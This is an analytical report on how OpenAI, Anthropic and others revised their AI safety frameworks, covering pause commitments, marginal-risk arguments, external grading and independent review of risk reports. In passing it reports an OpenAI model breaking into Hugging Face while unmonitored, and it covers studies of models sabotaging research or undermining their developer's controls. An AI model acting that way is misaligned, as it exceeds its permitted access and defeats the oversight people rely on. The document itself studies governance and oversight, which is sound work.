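The second rewrite followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any table that ties duties to ratings has this weakness, since a model that the company underrates gets too little protection. The safeguards OpenAI described in November partly solve the problem because they apply to frontier models whatever their rating.

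OpenAI had still not published the new framework by early December, so for three and a half months it had worked under a document it considered out of date, supplemented by separate announcements. It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team to apply that document. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

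### Anthropic's changes before 2026

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, the company runs further tests and speeds up its work on safeguards, but doesn't have to apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold so that it would have one while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that those abilities, at the level it had first set, called for ASL-3 protections.

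The same update loosened several numerical commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise of a sixfold buffer between a model and the dangerous level because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. It also moved its full round of tests from every three months to every six, because the faster schedule made teams put frequency ahead of quality. Both reasons are plausible, but each change also gave the company more discretion. But the update also added Anthropic's first threshold for AI research, which covers a danger the old policy had missed.

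Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop them from stealing a model's weights.

Anthropic argued that its biological threat model involves many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) would give them access more easily than a theft would. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require a theft. The argument about employees is the weakest because, although having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely, a single employee who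 published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

If Anthropic had kept the old wording, it would have had to protect the weights against these insiders or delay Claude Opus 4. Anthropic didn't say in its changelog whether it could have met the old standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the standard to correct a mistake or to avoid delaying a launch.

### What version 3.0 replaced

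On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, compared the old and new texts. The main differences, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are these:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Anthropic would pause development and release | No promise to pause |
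| Safeguards for later levels | Named for two levels ahead, though partly undefined | Named for the next level only |
| Security against state hackers (RAND's level 4) | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would write a case showing that it had made the risk acceptable | No threshold at this level |
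| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed without explanation |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must set out the total risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The Roadmap lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress toward them.

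Anthropic published an assessment of the old policy on the same day. It believes the policy forced its own staff to build stronger safeguards and led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The policy did not meet Anthropic's other hopes. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed the quick biology tests but nobody could show that the danger was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that higher levels would need were beyond any single company. RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible".

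Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but this would have defeated the purpose. It preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels.

Its models may have been closer than that suggests. On 11 February, less than two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic completed a version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was struggling to place clearly below a threshold for automating research. The new policy no longer has the entry-level threshold. In Anthropic's defence, it still published the report, which does much of what the old policy would have required at that level.

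### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 also introduced commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. The first two rows below concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
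| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a situation in which several companies reach this level at about the same time and some of them have weak protections. Anthropic considers something like this likely. The other two situations require strong evidence about competitors, who keep their best models private. Anthropic admits that it will often have to rely on its own judgement about which situation applies.

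Anthropic told investors in November that it might imminently meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Anthropic declares that it has met the threshold, the first row will require it to delay only if it can show that OpenAI, Google and everyone else are well behind.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main justification is a collective-action problem, in which each party has good reasons for a choice that leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. The risk of a catastrophe depends on all the leading developers. If one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence what others do. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic says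 this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who earlier wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, led the development of version 3.0. Williams and Freund report that he defends the change at length and calls the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest part of it. They also describe a second justification, that milder consequences for crossing a threshold may produce more truthful ratings. A company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would bring enormous costs or a pause.

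The argument about competition depends on what others would do if Anthropic stopped. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a believable signal of danger, because pausing is expensive, and that it might have pushed governments or rivals to act. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable but still justifies a release would attract much less attention. Anthropic assumes that competitors would carry on anyway, which nobody has tested, and that the industry is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Any developer could make the second claim about itself, and each has a commercial interest in believing it.

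Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been asking for it more forcefully. They wrote in March, when Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation was not likely. Both leading companies have since gone further. Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation when he announced the November pause, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly to slow the pace of development, and for government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI gave detailed proposals there only for cybersecurity and said that those on pace would follow soon.

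### Whether the promise to pause was ever binding

The strongest reply to Anthropic is that a promise was never binding if the company drops it once keeping it starts to hurt the company. The policy's history partly supports this. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, let it do so if it found that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause therefore depended on competitors' actions for the sixteen months before version 3.0.

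Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people took this as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of them now have less confidence in the company's new commitments.

Anthropic's old policy had some force even though it allowed an exception. If Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards, it would have had to use the exception openly, and journalists and regulators would have asked why. Version 3.0 removes the prospect of that embarrassment, which gave the old promise most of its force.

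The default has also changed. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements, which it could relax if it found that a competitor was less careful. It now starts with looser ones, which it will tighten if it has a clear lead or finds that its competitors are careful. The policy therefore no longer calls for strict safeguards when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which is most of the time.

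Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later came to view it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would make it lose its influence. It could keep the promise and later use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

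Their preference would be reasonable if those were the only choices. But they also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level. Neither would have set it back much against competitors. The collective-action argument explains why a company might refuse to promise an indefinite pause, but not why it should avoid promises like these.

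### Marginal risk

OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's collective-action argument both rely on reasoning about marginal risk. This reasoning is sound for one company's decision but misleading when applied to a whole industry, as a toy example shows.

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and attackers using them cause 100 expected deaths a year, half with each model. If one company withdrew its model, nine in ten of that model's attackers would switch to the other, so the withdrawal would prevent only a tenth of the 50 deaths, or five. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is five deaths a year, for a total of ten. But if both companies withdrew their models, they would prevent all 100 deaths. Neither company's estimate includes the other 90 because each assumes its rival's model will remain available.

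The same reasoning can lower standards step by step. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival, a third company can cite both as reasons to relax its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits this decline, but it only requires safeguards slightly stronger than the careless rival's. Google's allowance for weaker security where other companies' security is also weaker works in a similar way.

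Anthropic has the most detailed rules on using this argument. Suppose it finds that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and it wants to continue partly because its own contribution is small. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Other Risk Reports need only the approval of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

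Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. In the example above, it would have to report the 50 deaths as well as the five. This improves on merely claiming that others are just as bad, though the policy still lets the company go ahead.

### What the tables have cost their authors

In at least two cases, a table has made its author do something burdensome. This matters because a table that never did so would be little more than publicity.

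In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company credits the policy with forcing it to develop the filters in those protections, and says it could bear the costs. At OpenAI, the possibility of a Critical rating delayed work on Astra for several weeks.

Both cases are evidence that a table can change what a company does. But in both, the company could meet the requirement fairly quickly and then sell the model. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard just before the first case, so the requirement it met differed slightly from its original one.

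Security against state hackers and an open-ended pause would cost far more than a filter, and Anthropic changed these requirements in version 3.0 so that neither is an unconditional promise. No company has yet kept a commitment that expensive, so there is no evidence that a table could stop a developer from releasing an important model for long.

In November, however, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and stopped general releases, nine months after it had withdrawn its promise to pause. It did not announce that any of its competitor commitments applied, though in April it had added a statement that it might consider a pause in other circumstances. Its leaders were evidently willing to accept a setback that their table didn't require. That is encouraging about the present leaders, but it also means that the restraint depends on them and that they can end it when they choose.

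### Outside gradings

Two organisations have graded the frameworks. At one of them, SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risk, taken from industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores are only partly due to some companies lagging behind others. Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability level at which the company would pause development, and a systematic way of looking for unknown dangers.

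The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had a panel of independent experts grade eight companies for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The panel used 35 indicators in six areas, one of which was the quality of the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

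Both gradings rate the best companies as mediocre and the rest as worse. They are less useful for judging whether a table binds its author. SaferAI grades what a company has written, so a firm promise earns marks before anyone knows if the company will keep it. Both gradings came before version 3.0. A grader who rewards firm commitments would probably mark Anthropic down for dropping its promise to pause, while one who rewards openness might mark it up for the Risk Reports, and a single score would hide that difference.

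### Independent review of risk reports

Anthropic's current policy requires it to have an outside organisation review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It must also arrange a review, which may be private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they receive the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic can't stop them from publishing criticism, but they must not disclose confidential details.

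Anthropic has strengthened some of these rules and weakened others since February. In April, the trust gained the power to ask for a review and to approve the choice of reviewer. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing the full text of each report with all regular staff because some of the information had become too sensitive, and promised to share it with at least 200 of them instead. Fewer employees may now be able to compare the full and public versions, which is one of the few checks on what Anthropic leaves out.

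METR carried out several reviews before the policy required any. METR (2026) examined two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one. Its next review, of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, was more critical. METR found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

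The risk was low, but Anthropic had not shown that it was low. Separating these two points is useful because a company's own report tends to merge them. If Anthropic argued equally badly about a more dangerous model, the outside evidence might not support its conclusion.

In its review of the August report, METR could compare Anthropic's public estimate of its research speed-up with the less definite private one. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only an outsider who had read both versions could have made this comparison in public.

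Reviews also take time. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but METR published its reviews of the February and August reports more than two months after the end of those months. New models appear every few weeks, so such reviews are more useful for correcting a company's methods than for influencing a particular release.

Anthropic's right to redact limits what the public gains from METR's work, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report on the company's research. METR could at least say when Anthropic had used this right and whether the redacted material affected its findings.

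Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than outside evaluators had previously received. METR wants such assessments to become regular across the industry. Regular assessments would also provide some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's conditional promises require.

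### Assessors inside OpenAI

A reviewer who reads a company's report depends on what the company chose to put in it. Embedded assessors work inside the company, so they can look for evidence themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to give embedded assessors the same access as an employee, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle is to give a company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it.

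OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them explained their terms separately, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
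| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

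Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction removes much of the public benefit, since outsiders can already study released models. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

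Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove the confidential evidence behind that finding.

Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this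 kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

The pilots should still reveal more than a system card does, particularly about how models behave during training. All four organisations will study alignment, monitoring or the models' inner workings, subjects that OpenAI's main table hardly covers. OpenAI has not asked any of them to check whether it rated a model's dangerous capabilities correctly, or whether the safeguards for a Critical model are strong enough. The Safety Advisory Group and the executives it advises still make those judgements.
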